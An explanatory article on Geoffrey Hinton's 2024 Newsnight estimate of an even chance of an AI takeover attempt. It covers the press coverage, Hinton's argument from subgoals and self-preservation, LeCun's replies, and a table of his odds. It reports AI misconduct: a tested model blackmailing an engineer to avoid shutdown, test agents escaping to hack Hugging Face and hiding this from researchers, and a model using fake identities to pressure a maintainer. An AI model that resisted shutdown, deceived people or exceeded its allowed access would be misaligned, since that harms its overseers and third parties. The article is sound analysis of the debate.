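# Geoffrey Hinton on BBC Newsnight, May 2024: an even chance of facing an AI takeover attempt in five to 20 years

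## What did Hinton say on Newsnight, and how was it reported?

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist born in London in 1947, provided much of the foundation for today's AI through his work on neural networks. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. From 2013 he divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto. He left Google in May 2023, telling the BBC that he "can now just speak freely" about the dangers of AI. In October 2024 he and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

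In May 2024, Hinton gave an interview to Newsnight, the BBC's flagship news and current affairs programme. He guessed that there was about an even chance that people would have to deal with AI trying to take over between five and 20 years later. He also said he had advised people in Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, that a universal basic income was a good idea.

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement. In an AI takeover, AI systems would take control of the world's important decisions from people against their will. Hinton had described it to PBS in 2023 as super intelligent AI "taking over control from people". A takeover attempt is an attempt by AI to gain such control, whether or not it succeeds. Superintelligence is AI that is much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligent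 system might never attempt a takeover, an attempt might fail, and a successful takeover might leave everybody alive. Much of the coverage of the interview did not keep these possibilities separate.

### The interview

Faisal Islam, the BBC's economics editor, interviewed Hinton. The programme almost certainly aired on Friday 17 May 2024. A Substack post from the following week, *‘Pipe Dreams’ … the future of work*, links to a clip that Newsnight posted on X. X generates post IDs from the time of posting, and the ID in the link corresponds to 22:52 London time on the 17th.

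Newsnight later put a nine-minute video of Hinton on YouTube, and a Japanese blogger posted a full speech-recognition transcript of it in *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). News reports from May 2024 quote him in slightly different wording, and a few of their quotations do not appear in the video. The reports were probably based on a written account or a longer cut.

In the video, Hinton discusses the risk of AI taking control first and turns to jobs late in the interview. Islam opened by asking whether the world was getting to grips with the problem. Hinton said he was as concerned as before, but pleased that people now took seriously the idea that AI would get smarter than them and might "want to take control away from us". A few years earlier, they had thought it was science fiction. His own worry came partly from trying large chatbots, first one at Google and then OpenAI's GPT-4, which he found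 to be like "a not very good expert at more or less everything". It also came from realising that many copies of one neural network can each study different data and then share what they learn, which people can do only slowly.

Hinton said that almost every AI expert he knew believed AI would exceed human intelligence, and it was "just a question of when". He said they disagreed widely about what would happen next. His friend LeCun expected AI to do as people told it, while others were certain that it would take control. Hinton thought there was "a significant chance" that it would, which he put at "much more" than 1%.

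Islam asked whether AI could at least be kept out of the armed forces. Hinton doubted it, because current legislation, including the European Union's, had a clause exempting military uses. Islam brought up the use of AI to generate thousands of targets in current conflicts, which Hinton called the thin end of the wedge. He was most concerned about the point when such systems could "autonomously make the decision to kill people", as robot soldiers would. He thought something like the Geneva Conventions might eventually regulate them, but only after "very nasty things" had happened. He was somewhat encouraged by how well the international agreement on chemical weapons had worked, but still expected a military race involving Russia and China.

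When Islam suggested that Hinton was worried about "extinction-level events", Hinton answered, without adopting the phrase, that "we should distinguish these different risks". He said autonomous weapons were clearly coming and would be dangerous whether or not AI was smarter than people. He regarded that danger as quite separate from the risk of AI going rogue and trying to take over. Nobody knew whether people could prevent that, he said, so they should put huge resources into finding out while AI was still less intelligent than them.

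Only then, more than halfway through, did the conversation reach work. Hinton was "very worried about AI taking over lots of mundane jobs". The gain in productivity ought to be good news, but he expected the wealth to go to the rich rather than to the people who lost their jobs, widening a gap that helps right-wing populists to win elections. Islam raised basic income, and Hinton said that he believed in it but that it would not be enough, since many people get their self-respect from their work. He added that people in Downing Street had consulted him and that he had recommended it. (The government's answer to reporters was that it had no plans for one.)

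Hinton made his statement about a takeover immediately afterwards. He then complained that no government would regulate military uses and that most of the regulations "have no teeth". Drawing on his experience at Google, he said the company had held back its big chatbots out of concern for its reputation if they told lies, until Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing and left Google no choice. He expected competition to speed up development everywhere and leave too little effort for safety. Asked what a young person should study, he recommended plumbing, because AI was not yet good at physical manipulation.

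### The takeover sentence

Islam reminded Hinton of an earlier estimate, a "10 to 20% risk of them taking over", and asked whether he was now more certain that the matter would need addressing within five years, perhaps in the next parliament. Hinton replied with an estimate for a different event. HRreview and TechSpot quoted him as guessing that between five and 20 years from then there was "a probability of half" that people would "have to confront the problem of AI trying to take over". In the video, he says "about a half" instead of "half" and "them" instead of "AI". The post *‘Pipe Dreams’*, apparently a separate transcription, also has "about" and "them", so the printed quotation appears to have been lightly edited, which makes the number sound a little firmer than it did on air.

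Hinton presented the figure as "my guess", which makes it a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly he believed the prediction. He cited no model or survey, and nobody can measure how often AI systems of this kind try to take over because none have existed yet.

Hinton's range of five to 20 years runs from mid-2029 to mid-2044. Islam had asked about the next five years, and the range starts where those years end, so Hinton's answer was partly a mild no to the question about the next parliament.

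The phrase "have to confront the problem" is the least clear part of Hinton's statement. It most naturally means that AI systems attempt a takeover and people have to respond. It could also mean, more loosely, that the possibility becomes pressing enough to demand action. Islam's question gives that reading some support, because he had asked when the issue would "have to be addressed". Hinton did not say which he meant. The rest of this account uses the first reading, as the reports did.

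Hinton's even chance was of AI "trying to" take over, which leaves open how many attempts would succeed. The only odds of success he offered in the video were "much more" than 1%. The 10 to 20% that Islam put to him was also about taking over, so the even chance of an attempt is no evidence that Hinton had suddenly become several times more pessimistic. Working out how the two figures fit together requires looking at his other estimates. The other half of the probability includes futures in which AI stays below human level until 2044, superintelligence arrives and does as people say, or the attempt comes in 2045, so it is not the chance of safety.

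### The coverage in May 2024

Most outlets led on basic income. *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton recommends UBI as AI takes jobs* (2024), which the Philippine site Inquirer.net ran on 20 May, discusses jobs and payments throughout and never mentions a takeover. Tech Newsday's *Geoffrey Hinton, “Godfather of AI” warns of economic and social impact* (2024), from the same day, also opens with basic income. The choice is understandable, since Hinton had been warning about AI taking control for a year, whereas a conversation with Downing Street about cash payments was new and political. But it reversed the interview's emphasis, and many readers would have learned that Hinton feared for routine jobs without learning that he had also estimated the chance of an AI takeover attempt.

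HRreview, a British site for personnel managers, published the fullest of the trade reports. It also led with basic income, but it quoted the takeover sentence in full. The report then added that a takeover attempt "could lead to human extinction" if AI came to surpass human capabilities. This wording treats extinction as a possible result of an attempt, separate from the attempt itself.

TechSpot, a technology news site, also quoted Hinton's sentence accurately, but then wrote that such a scenario "would lead to an extinction-level event". Anyone who takes both sentences at face value will conclude that there is an even chance of extinction within 20 years. Hinton gave no extinction figure in the video, and the phrase about extinction-level events was Islam's. TechSpot may well have taken the link between takeover and extinction from other coverage, because several other outlets used nearly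 the same phrase.

The same report took two other remarks out of context. It quoted Hinton saying "Look at how it was five years ago" as though he were commenting on AI in 2024. *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (Confino, 2024), a Nobel-week profile in Fortune, records that the line comes from the New York Times in 2023. This error does little more than shift his comparison by a year. The placement of his remark about machines deciding for themselves to kill people is more misleading. TechSpot put it straight after the takeover passage and a mention of subgoals (intermediate aims that a system adopts on the way to its main goal), where it reads like a description of what a rogue AI would do. Hinton had been talking about armies buying weapons, the risk he told Islam to keep separate. TechSpot's next sentence, on American policy for nuclear weapons, restores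 some of the military context.

IBTimes UK's *'AI Godfather' Says AI Will 'Take Lots Of Mundane Jobs'* omits the even odds and replaces the takeover attempt with extinction. According to its summary, Hinton believed that within five to 20 years AI "could pose an extinction-level threat to humanity". This is more frightening than his original statement, because the event is worse, but also vaguer, because "could" gives no probability. The article also quotes Hinton as saying he was "apprehensive" about AI taking mundane jobs. In the video, and in the other reports that quote the line in English, he is "very worried". IBTimes UK seems to have put a writer's paraphrase in quotation marks, which makes him sound less concerned.

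Benzinga's *'Universal Basic Income Was A Good Idea'* mentioned job losses and an "Extinction-Level Threat From Tech" in its headline, but omitted Hinton's sentence about a takeover and the 50% probability he gave it. Benzinga discloses in a note at the end that it produced the article partly with its own AI tool. ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, based its report on Business Insider's. Its English text describes Hinton as worried about "simple jobs" and consulted by "the Downing Street people", apparently because the text was translated out of English and back. Hinton's word was "mundane", and "simple" is a poor substitute because he said later in the interview that he expected many "mid-level intellectual jobs" to go.

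Direct responses to the takeover figure from that month are scarce, and no named AI researcher appears to have answered it in public. TechSpot contrasted Hinton's view with LeCun's, but it used LeCun's description of the alleged threat to humanity as "preposterously ridiculous", which dated from 2023. The exception among commentators is the post *‘Pipe Dreams’*, which quoted Hinton's sentence and connected it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that destroys life on Earth in order to make paperclips. It also mentioned the opposing view that chatbots only parrot back what people tell them, before turning to what it called the "more prosaic threat" to employment. It introduced the quotation as being about a "non-zero chance" that AI will go rogue, although Hinton had put the chance at one in two.

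### The second life of the interview

On 9 October 2024, the day after the Nobel announcement, Newsnight put the interview on YouTube under a new title, which featured the "Godfather of AI" on AI "exceeding human intelligence" and "trying to take over" but did not mention jobs or basic income. Lifeboat Foundation's *‘Godfather of AI’ on AI “exceeding human intelligence*, a repost by a group concerned with the far future, kept the title and description and added a line above them about the need to merge with superintelligent technology. The takeover sentence, a detail low down in most of the May reports, was now the main reason given to watch the interview, a change of emphasis that did not require misquoting Hinton.

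The video's editing has a similar effect. It opens with a short trailer that joins two statements Hinton made nearly five minutes apart in the interview: that almost every expert he knows expects AI to exceed human intelligence, and that there are even odds of having to confront a takeover attempt. The trailer also omits the words "My guess is" from the start of the second statement, at least in the machine transcript. A viewer who hears only the trailer could easily think the experts support both claims, although Hinton had said that they disagreed about control.

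Viewers still took different things from it. The Japanese blogger used the trailer's two statements as his headline, with an arrow from the first to the second. He objected that even odds were far too low, because people would inevitably lose control if AI was bound to outgrow human intelligence. *Nobel Winner and Godfather of AI* (Farouk, 2024), a post on a blog about inequality, described the danger to humanity as a longer-term matter and was mostly about basic income. It also introduced the conversation as an "interview following his award", although the description under the video dates it to May 2024, five months before the prize. The mistake makes Hinton's guess look like a considered statement he made as a laureate.

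Hinton spoke to reporters that week, but his new remarks were less specific. Jersey Evening Post (2024) quoted him as saying that quite a few good researchers expected AI to become more intelligent than people "sometime in the next 20 years", a claim about capability. University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world* reported that he told the BBC he was worried about systems that "might eventually take control". Firstpost's *'AI will eventually take control'* (2024) changed "might" to "will" but kept the quotation marks. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton told its interviewer that he hoped the award would make people take his fears more seriously. Confino's profile drew on Hinton's interviews with 60 Minutes, NPR and the New York Times, and did not use the Newsnight figure.

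Two later statements are easy to confuse with the one from May. CKPGToday's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* reported that at a press conference in Stockholm in December 2024, Hinton again spoke of five to 20 years, but as the time in which superintelligence could arrive. In January 2026 he gave Newsnight a separate interview, with Paddy O'Connell. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) reports that in this interview he expected superintelligence in roughly ten years.

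## Why did he expect AI to try to take over, and what do critics answer?

Hinton has mostly explained in other interviews, starting in the week he left Google, why he expects AI to seek control. He argues that systems pursuing the goals people give them would seek control because it would help with almost any goal. He does not assume that AI will be conscious or hostile.

### The argument

Hinton expects AI to become more capable than people partly because he thinks digital systems have a better way of learning than the brain does. For most of his career he had assumed the brain was the better design. According to The Spectator Australia's *'We may be history'* (2023), he changed his mind after a Google language model explained why a joke was funny.

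The advantage is the sharing between copies that he mentioned on Newsnight. He explained it in a July 2025 conference interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). During training, each batch of data yields a gradient, a list of how far to adjust every weight (the strength of a connection). Developers average the gradients from all the copies and apply the result to each copy. People can't share learning this way because no two brains have the same wiring. Hinton put a spoken sentence at about 100 bits of information, whereas copies with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits each time they average, at least ten billion times as much.

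Developers already use this kind of sharing to train large models. The claim that AI will therefore surpass people at nearly everything is still a forecast, though a less bold one in 2026 than in 2023. Fast learning alone also doesn't give a system a reason to seek control.

Hinton argues that AI's motive to take over would come from subgoals. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports him saying in May 2023 that people have inherent motivations, such as finding food and staying alive, and that AI systems do not. He worried that someone would "wire into them" the ability to create subgoals. By 2025 he was describing this ability as a basic requirement for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. For example, anyone travelling from Switzerland to North America needs the subgoal of getting to an airport. Companies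 now build and sell AI agents, so this part of the argument can be observed directly.

The next step is that agents will find control useful whatever their task. Hinton's illustration is a baby in a highchair who drops a spoon, watches his mother pick it up and drops it again. He thinks the baby is trying to get control of his mother, because control makes other goals easier. (LeCun tells a very similar story in LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, but his babies throw toys off the highchair to find out about gravity. Behaviour alone does not settle the motive, a difficulty that returns with the AI tests below.)

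Hinton gave a fuller example in a September 2026 interview with the Atlantic, summarised in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). Someone asks an AI agent to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that the request was meant to give people a better world and drop that plan. Hinton still worries about the smart one because it has to keep running to finish the job, which gives it a reason to stop people switching it off. It also needs governments and power companies to act, and they are slow. If an AI is much smarter than people, Hinton said, it will often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done". In this version emissions fall and nobody dies, but it is still a takeover if people object and can no longer decide.

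The computer scientist Stuart Russell showed that the logic holds in a very simple case in a 2019 online exchange with LeCun and others, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot gets a reward of 1 only for fetching coffee, and there is a chance *p* that a person will switch it off first. If the robot leaves the person alone, it can expect a reward of 1 − *p*. If it can disable the person by pressing a button, without losing any reward, it can expect the full 1. It will therefore press the button whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

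Russell's robot faces no penalty for pressing. If its designers add a penalty *c*, it presses only when *p* is greater than *c*. Much of the disagreement with LeCun is about whether designers can attach a large enough penalty to every harmful action, including those they have not thought of. Real AI systems are also much more complicated than a robot with one known reward, so the proof does not establish that they will seek control. That remains a conjecture, which tests can provide evidence for or against.

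Hinton's argument from evolution requires less planning by the AI. He asked The Spectator Australia's interviewer to imagine several AI systems at human level or above. If one of them got the idea of making many copies of itself, the one best at copying itself would displace the others, as more infectious variants of a virus do. He saw no clear reason why being nice to people would help a system win. Digital systems are also hard to eliminate, because a saved set of weights can run again on any suitable computer. Selection among things that copy themselves is well established in biology, but applying it to AI is the most speculative part of Hinton's case, because for now people choose which models to copy, and they tend to choose the ones they find useful.

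His remaining point is about whether an attempt would succeed. He knows of only one case of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. Evolution has made the mother unable to bear the baby's crying, and the gap in intelligence between them is small. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he compared human supervision of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an adult. It is a loose observation that the less intelligent rarely control the more intelligent, and nobody has experience of the case he extrapolates to, humans controlling superintelligent AI.

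### LeCun's objection and Hinton's reply

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start AMI Labs, thinks the fear confuses intelligence with the urge to dominate. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* in 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply them. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, they wrote, but AI did not go through natural selection. LeCun's favourite example is the orangutan, which is clever but largely solitary and has no use for dominance. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he summarised Hinton's view as the belief that a more intelligent entity will want to take over the world, and called it "just wrong". In January 2024 he told TIME that people set the goals of AI systems, that building in a wish to dominate would be stupid, and that nobody would buy the result.

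This answers a claim that Hinton does not make, since he said in 2023 that AI has no built-in drives. When Thompson put LeCun's view to him in 2025, he replied that an agent would work out that it had to survive to get things done: "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out by them." The point about natural selection does count against his evolutionary argument, but only while AI systems are not competing to copy themselves.

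LeCun addressed subgoals directly in his 2019 reply to Russell. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, he wrote, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off. He argued that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that designers could add new terms to the objective if the machine behaved badly in unforeseen ways. He also argued that people can physically attack a machine however intelligent it is, just as a virus can kill a person. (Hinton uses a virus for the opposite purpose, noting that Covid harmed people but was never in charge.) LeCun further claimed that a second machine built only to stop a rogue one would win, given similar computing resources. Zador added that attacking people will rarely be the best plan, because they retaliate. In the coffee example, both men are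 arguing that *c* will be large.

LeCun had mentioned that Facebook no longer maximised clicks, which Russell took as proof that capable companies do put the wrong objective into powerful systems. Zador had suggested that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch instead of killing anyone, but Russell replied that researchers were trying to prevent that too. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the issue was whether people could give machines the right values, and he was not sure that they could.

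In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), a transcript from the day before Hinton's interview, LeCun described systems that can only pursue a given objective within guardrails, which he said would make them "safe by construction". He compared the risk of such a system harming people to the risk of the next jetliner blowing up. He granted that designing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem".

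But he was describing an architecture he proposes, not the large language models that companies now deploy. He said in the same interview that these models get their objective from the user's prompt, which is a very weak specification. His reassurance about language models was instead that they are too limited to do major harm because they cannot really reason or plan. Hinton answered that they were getting better in all those respects, and the events of 2026 support him on that point.

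Hinton and LeCun disagree less about the remedy than their public quarrel suggests. In August 2025 Hinton proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, arguing that trying to keep it permanently subservient would not work. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own plan, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, but his guardrails include subservience to people as well as empathy. Both men also expect good AI to restrain bad AI, Hinton because he thinks people will be unable to. They still disagree about whether people can stay in charge. LeCun told Manyika that even when AI systems are better than people at research, "we will still be their boss", as a professor can be the boss of a brilliant student. The professor is a fair counterexample to Hinton's rule about intelligence and control, but professor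 and student are far closer in ability than Hinton expects people and superintelligence to be.

Other critics doubt the premises. In October 2025 The Conversation asked five Australian researchers whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*). Simon Coghlan, an ethicist at the University of Melbourne, argued that language models cannot act as people can because they lack a reliable capacity for logical and factual understanding. He saw little evidence that a superintelligence able to devastate the world was coming soon. Snoswell called current systems "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns in text without understanding it, and said the real danger lies in how people choose to build and deploy them. Hinton could accept that last point, because in his account, too, people give AI the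 ability to form subgoals. The claim that models lack the understanding to act as people do is harder to maintain after 2026, because AI agents have since carried out long, coordinated intrusions.

### Tests and incidents in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Hinton cited as evidence a language model "deciding to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off". He said that nobody had trained it to do this. It had picked up the tactic from text on the internet and used it because it could not achieve its goals if it was off. The episode came from Anthropic's safety test of its model Claude Opus 4, in which the engineer was fictional.

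The motive for the observed blackmail attempt is Hinton's interpretation. A reader of the newsletter Human Progress put the rival view well in a comment, arguing that models that resist shutdown in one setup comply in another when the wording changes, which looks more like role-play than a lasting wish to survive. Hinton's own explanation is compatible with role-play, since the internet is full of stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. But Russell's robot has no lasting wish to survive either, and resists only when being switched off would stop it from getting the coffee. A threat an agent sends while role-playing can also do as much harm as a sincere one.

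The incidents of 2026 had real victims. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), called this "the kind of development once seen only in science fiction". The attackers were hundreds of agents working together. According to Coleman (2026), in *AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages*, a personal newsletter, they were trying to get the answer key to a cybersecurity test. The Irish Times' *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026) reported that experimental models from both companies had reached the wider web without the companies knowing. In September, OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards.

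In another case that summer, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing models' hacking abilities. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safety filters, so this was not an escape. TIC's en la Web's *Hinton avisa de más IAs fuera de control* (2026), a Spanish blog post on the institute's report, says there were 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. An Anthropic model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its real maintainer. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop a standard method of training chatbots, described the case at the Hinton Lectures and said the agent "ran into humans as an obstacle".

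IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* (2026) reported that Hinton reacted in August by calling advanced AI "new kinds of beings" whose goals people may find increasingly hard to predict. In September he stressed that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had worked out how to collaborate and had hidden their actions from the researchers.

These cases are good evidence for the middle step of his argument. Agents with narrow assignments adopted gaining access, concealment and deception as subgoals, though they had not been told to deceive and had no built-in urge to dominate. The cases also cast some doubt on LeCun's assurance that designers would add any missing safeguards, although OpenAI's systems are not the kind he recommends. They don't support the evolutionary argument, because none of the accounts describes AI systems displacing others by copying themselves.

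However, the agents took control only of particular computers and accounts, to complete hacking tasks they were already working on. These were not attempts to take over the world, and nothing in the reports suggests that the agents wanted power over people's decisions in general. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as finding that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. The summer's agents had shown some skill at hiding their actions and evading oversight. Christiano told the Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of an actual takeover within three years.

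## What does "a probability of half" mean beside his other figures?

Hinton has given odds on AI many times since 2023, including 50% in one month and 10 to 20% in another. The figures differ mostly because they refer to different events and periods, but some inconsistency remains.

We can define a subjective probability by the bets a person should be willing to take. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 0.5 should be equally willing to take either side of an even-money bet on rain. One person's probabilities also have to be consistent with each other, even when there are no past cases to check them against. For example, AI cannot take over without trying to, so a takeover cannot be more likely than an attempt over the same period.

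In May 2023 Hinton gave a reason for saying 50% that has little to do with evidence. The Spectator Australia asked him how likely it was that AI could wipe out billions of people, and he answered, "I don't want to give a number". When pressed, he offered what he called a very sloppy summary of Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century French philosopher: if there are two alternatives and you have very little understanding of what is going on, you say 50%. Philosophers call this rule the principle of indifference and usually associate it with Pierre-Simon Laplace rather than Pascal.

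The rule's answer depends on how one counts the alternatives. "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't" get a half each, but if the alternatives are that superintelligence never arrives, arrives and obeys, or arrives and takes over, each gets a third. Someone who applied the rule separately to "will AI try?" and "will AI take over?" would get a half for both, which is possible only if an attempt is certain to succeed. Hinton did not mention the rule on Newsnight, and his half there may rest on more than ignorance, though the rule would have produced the same number.

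### The figures from 2023 to 2026

According to The Asia Business Daily's *There Is a 50% Chance That AI Surpassing Humans Will Seize Control*, a New Year interview for Korean readers, Hinton said in December 2023 that there was a 50% chance that AI would surpass human intelligence in five to 20 years, and a 50% chance that AI which had done so would seize control. He gave the same period on Newsnight five months later, but for a takeover attempt rather than for AI surpassing human intelligence. The month after Newsnight, he gave a 50% chance only for AI becoming more intelligent than people within 20 years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*.

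He explained the lower figure in a question-and-answer session that METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, put online in June 2024. He said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was less. Taking account of "the opinions of everybody I know", he put it at 10 to 20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on extinction from AI, quotes the "more than 50 percent" as his personal estimate but leaves out the 10 to 20%.

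Since then he has mostly used the lower figure in public, but the event it refers to has kept changing. In December 2024 it was the end of humanity within 30 years, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ Revises His Odds of AI Destroying Humanity* (2024), a blog post about his appearance on BBC Radio 4's Today programme. In April 2025 it was AI taking control, an estimate he called a "wild guess" in the CBS interview reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025). Digital Watch summarised his July 2025 estimate as a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. By September 2026 the event was "societal collapse", as worded in *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026).

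If extinction and takeover had the same probability over the same period, every takeover would kill everybody. Hinton came close to that view on Newsnight in January 2026. Stellar Moments' *We Created Beings More Intelligent Than Us, and We're Not Ready* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems that don't care about people "will probably wipe us out". More likely, he has one number for AI going catastrophically wrong, and the exact event it refers to depends on the question and the reporter.

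His timelines have changed more clearly than his odds. His April 2025 estimate for superintelligence, four to 19 years, covers the same calendar years as "five to 20" did in May 2024 (2029 to 2044), although PPC Land reported it as a significant acceleration. The real change was that he added "a good chance" of ten years or less. In January 2026 his own estimate was about ten years. *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), from the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that he told Newsnight's Victoria Derbyshire that September that he used to think 30 to 50 years, then ten to 20, and now perhaps ten or even less. The article applies those years to the catastrophe itself, but they look much more like his timelines for superintelligence.

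In the same interview he said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", as quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (The News International, 2026). In October he told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything specific, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). Asked in November whether AI might exterminate mankind, he gave no number but told Kennedy that there was "a significant chance of that" (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, 2026).

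| Date | Event | Horizon | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI kills humanity | None given | 50%, as a rule for ignorance | The Spectator Australia |
| December 2023 | AI surpasses human intelligence | 5 to 20 years | 50% | The Asia Business Daily |
| December 2023 | AI that has surpassed people seizes control | None given | 50% | The Asia Business Daily |
| May 2024 | People have to confront AI trying to take over | 5 to 20 years | About 50% | BBC Newsnight |
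| June 2024 | AI becomes more intelligent than people | 20 years | 50% | BNN Bloomberg |
| June 2024 | "Existential threat" | None given | Above 50% (own view); 10 to 20% (after weighing others' views) | METR session; first figure also in If Anyone Builds It |
| December 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years | 10 to 20% | *‘Godfather of AI’ Revises His Odds of AI Destroying Humanity* |
| April 2025 | AI takes control | None given | 10 to 20%, a "wild guess" | Nolan |
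| April 2025 | Superintelligence arrives | 4 to 19 years | "A good chance" of 10 years or less | PPC Land |
| July 2025 | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | 20% | Digital Watch |
| January 2026 | Superintelligence arrives | About 10 years | No odds | Stellar Moments |
| September 2026 | AI kills all people | 10 years | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | The News International |
| October 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | Coming decades | 10 to 20%, his standing figure | Constantin |
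| November 2026 | AI exterminates mankind | None given | "A significant chance" | Kennedy |

### Attempt and success

The Newsnight half and the 10 to 20% fit together if the half is for an attempt and the lower figure is for a takeover over the same years. The chance of a takeover is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds:

P(takeover) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

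If the chance of an attempt is 0.5, Hinton's 10 to 20% figure implies that an attempt would have a 20 to 40% chance of succeeding (0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4). If the 10 to 20% covers 30 years, as it did in December 2024, less of that risk falls before 2044, so the implied chance of success is lower.

That is consistent, but it means people would defeat most takeover attempts, which is surprisingly hopeful for someone who compares people and superintelligence to a small child and an adult. It makes more sense if he was including early attempts by AI that is not yet much smarter than people.

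Taken literally, the Newsnight sentence gives an even chance of a takeover attempt between 2029 and 2044. But Hinton may have meant that smarter AI will arrive in those years and that, once it does, there is an even chance it will try to take over. The overall chance of an attempt then also depends on whether smarter AI arrives. If that is 50-50, as he told BNN Bloomberg a month later, the chance of an attempt is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A 10 to 20% chance of a takeover would then mean that AI succeeds in 40 to 80% of attempts, which sounds more like Hinton's view.

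The literal reading is also hard to reconcile with the June figure. If smarter AI has a half chance of arriving by 2044, and a takeover attempt has a half chance too, then almost every future in which smarter AI arrives by then must also include an attempt by then (unless weaker systems try). Hinton has never claimed to be that sure. In December 2023 he gave the two probabilities separately, and he may have combined them on Newsnight. Still, he did not say "if" on air, so the conditional reading is a guess about what he meant.

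His own figure of more than 50% is harder to reconcile with the Newsnight figure. If the "existential threat" is AI taking over, its probability by 2044 can't be above a half when the probability of an attempt by then is only a half. The two figures must cover different events or different periods. A different period is the easier explanation, because he gave no time limit in the METR session and an attempt in 2050 would count. The threat could also include people using AI to cause a catastrophe, which requires no takeover attempt by AI.

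Hinton would have to defer heavily to other people to get from 50% to 10 to 20%. Suppose he starts at 0.5 and everyone he listens to says 0.01. If he gives their view 70% of the weight, he gets 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.157. Some forecasters instead average the logarithms of the odds, which gives extreme opinions more influence, and he would then need to give their view only about 38% of the weight to reach 0.15. There is no sign that Hinton did either calculation, but the 10 to 20% partly reflects the opinions of people he knows, so it could change because they changed their minds or because he met different people.

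Deferring like this is sensible if the others know things he doesn't, but less so if they are repeating each other or if their views follow their interests. The higher figure is what Hinton himself believes, and the lower one is his best advice on what to believe. On Newsnight he said "my guess", so the half may belong with the higher figure.

### A revision that did not happen, and a borrowed 10%

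The half Hinton gave on Newsnight was the chance of a takeover attempt, and the 10 to 20% he gave in December 2024 was the chance of extinction, so he didn't cut his estimate between the two. The 10 to 20% figure also predates the half, since Islam had quoted it to him in the question he was answering.

On the Today programme, Hinton was asked whether his view had changed since he gave an earlier figure of 10%. He said, "Not really, 10 to 20". Told that this was higher, he replied, "If anything", which suggests that any revision was upwards. 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese commentary, identifies the person who told him the figure was going up as the former chancellor Sajid Javid.

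The confusion in September 2026 was over who had given the figure of over 10%. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), relaying the BBC, also attributes the figure to Hubinger. Newsnight then asked Hinton about it.

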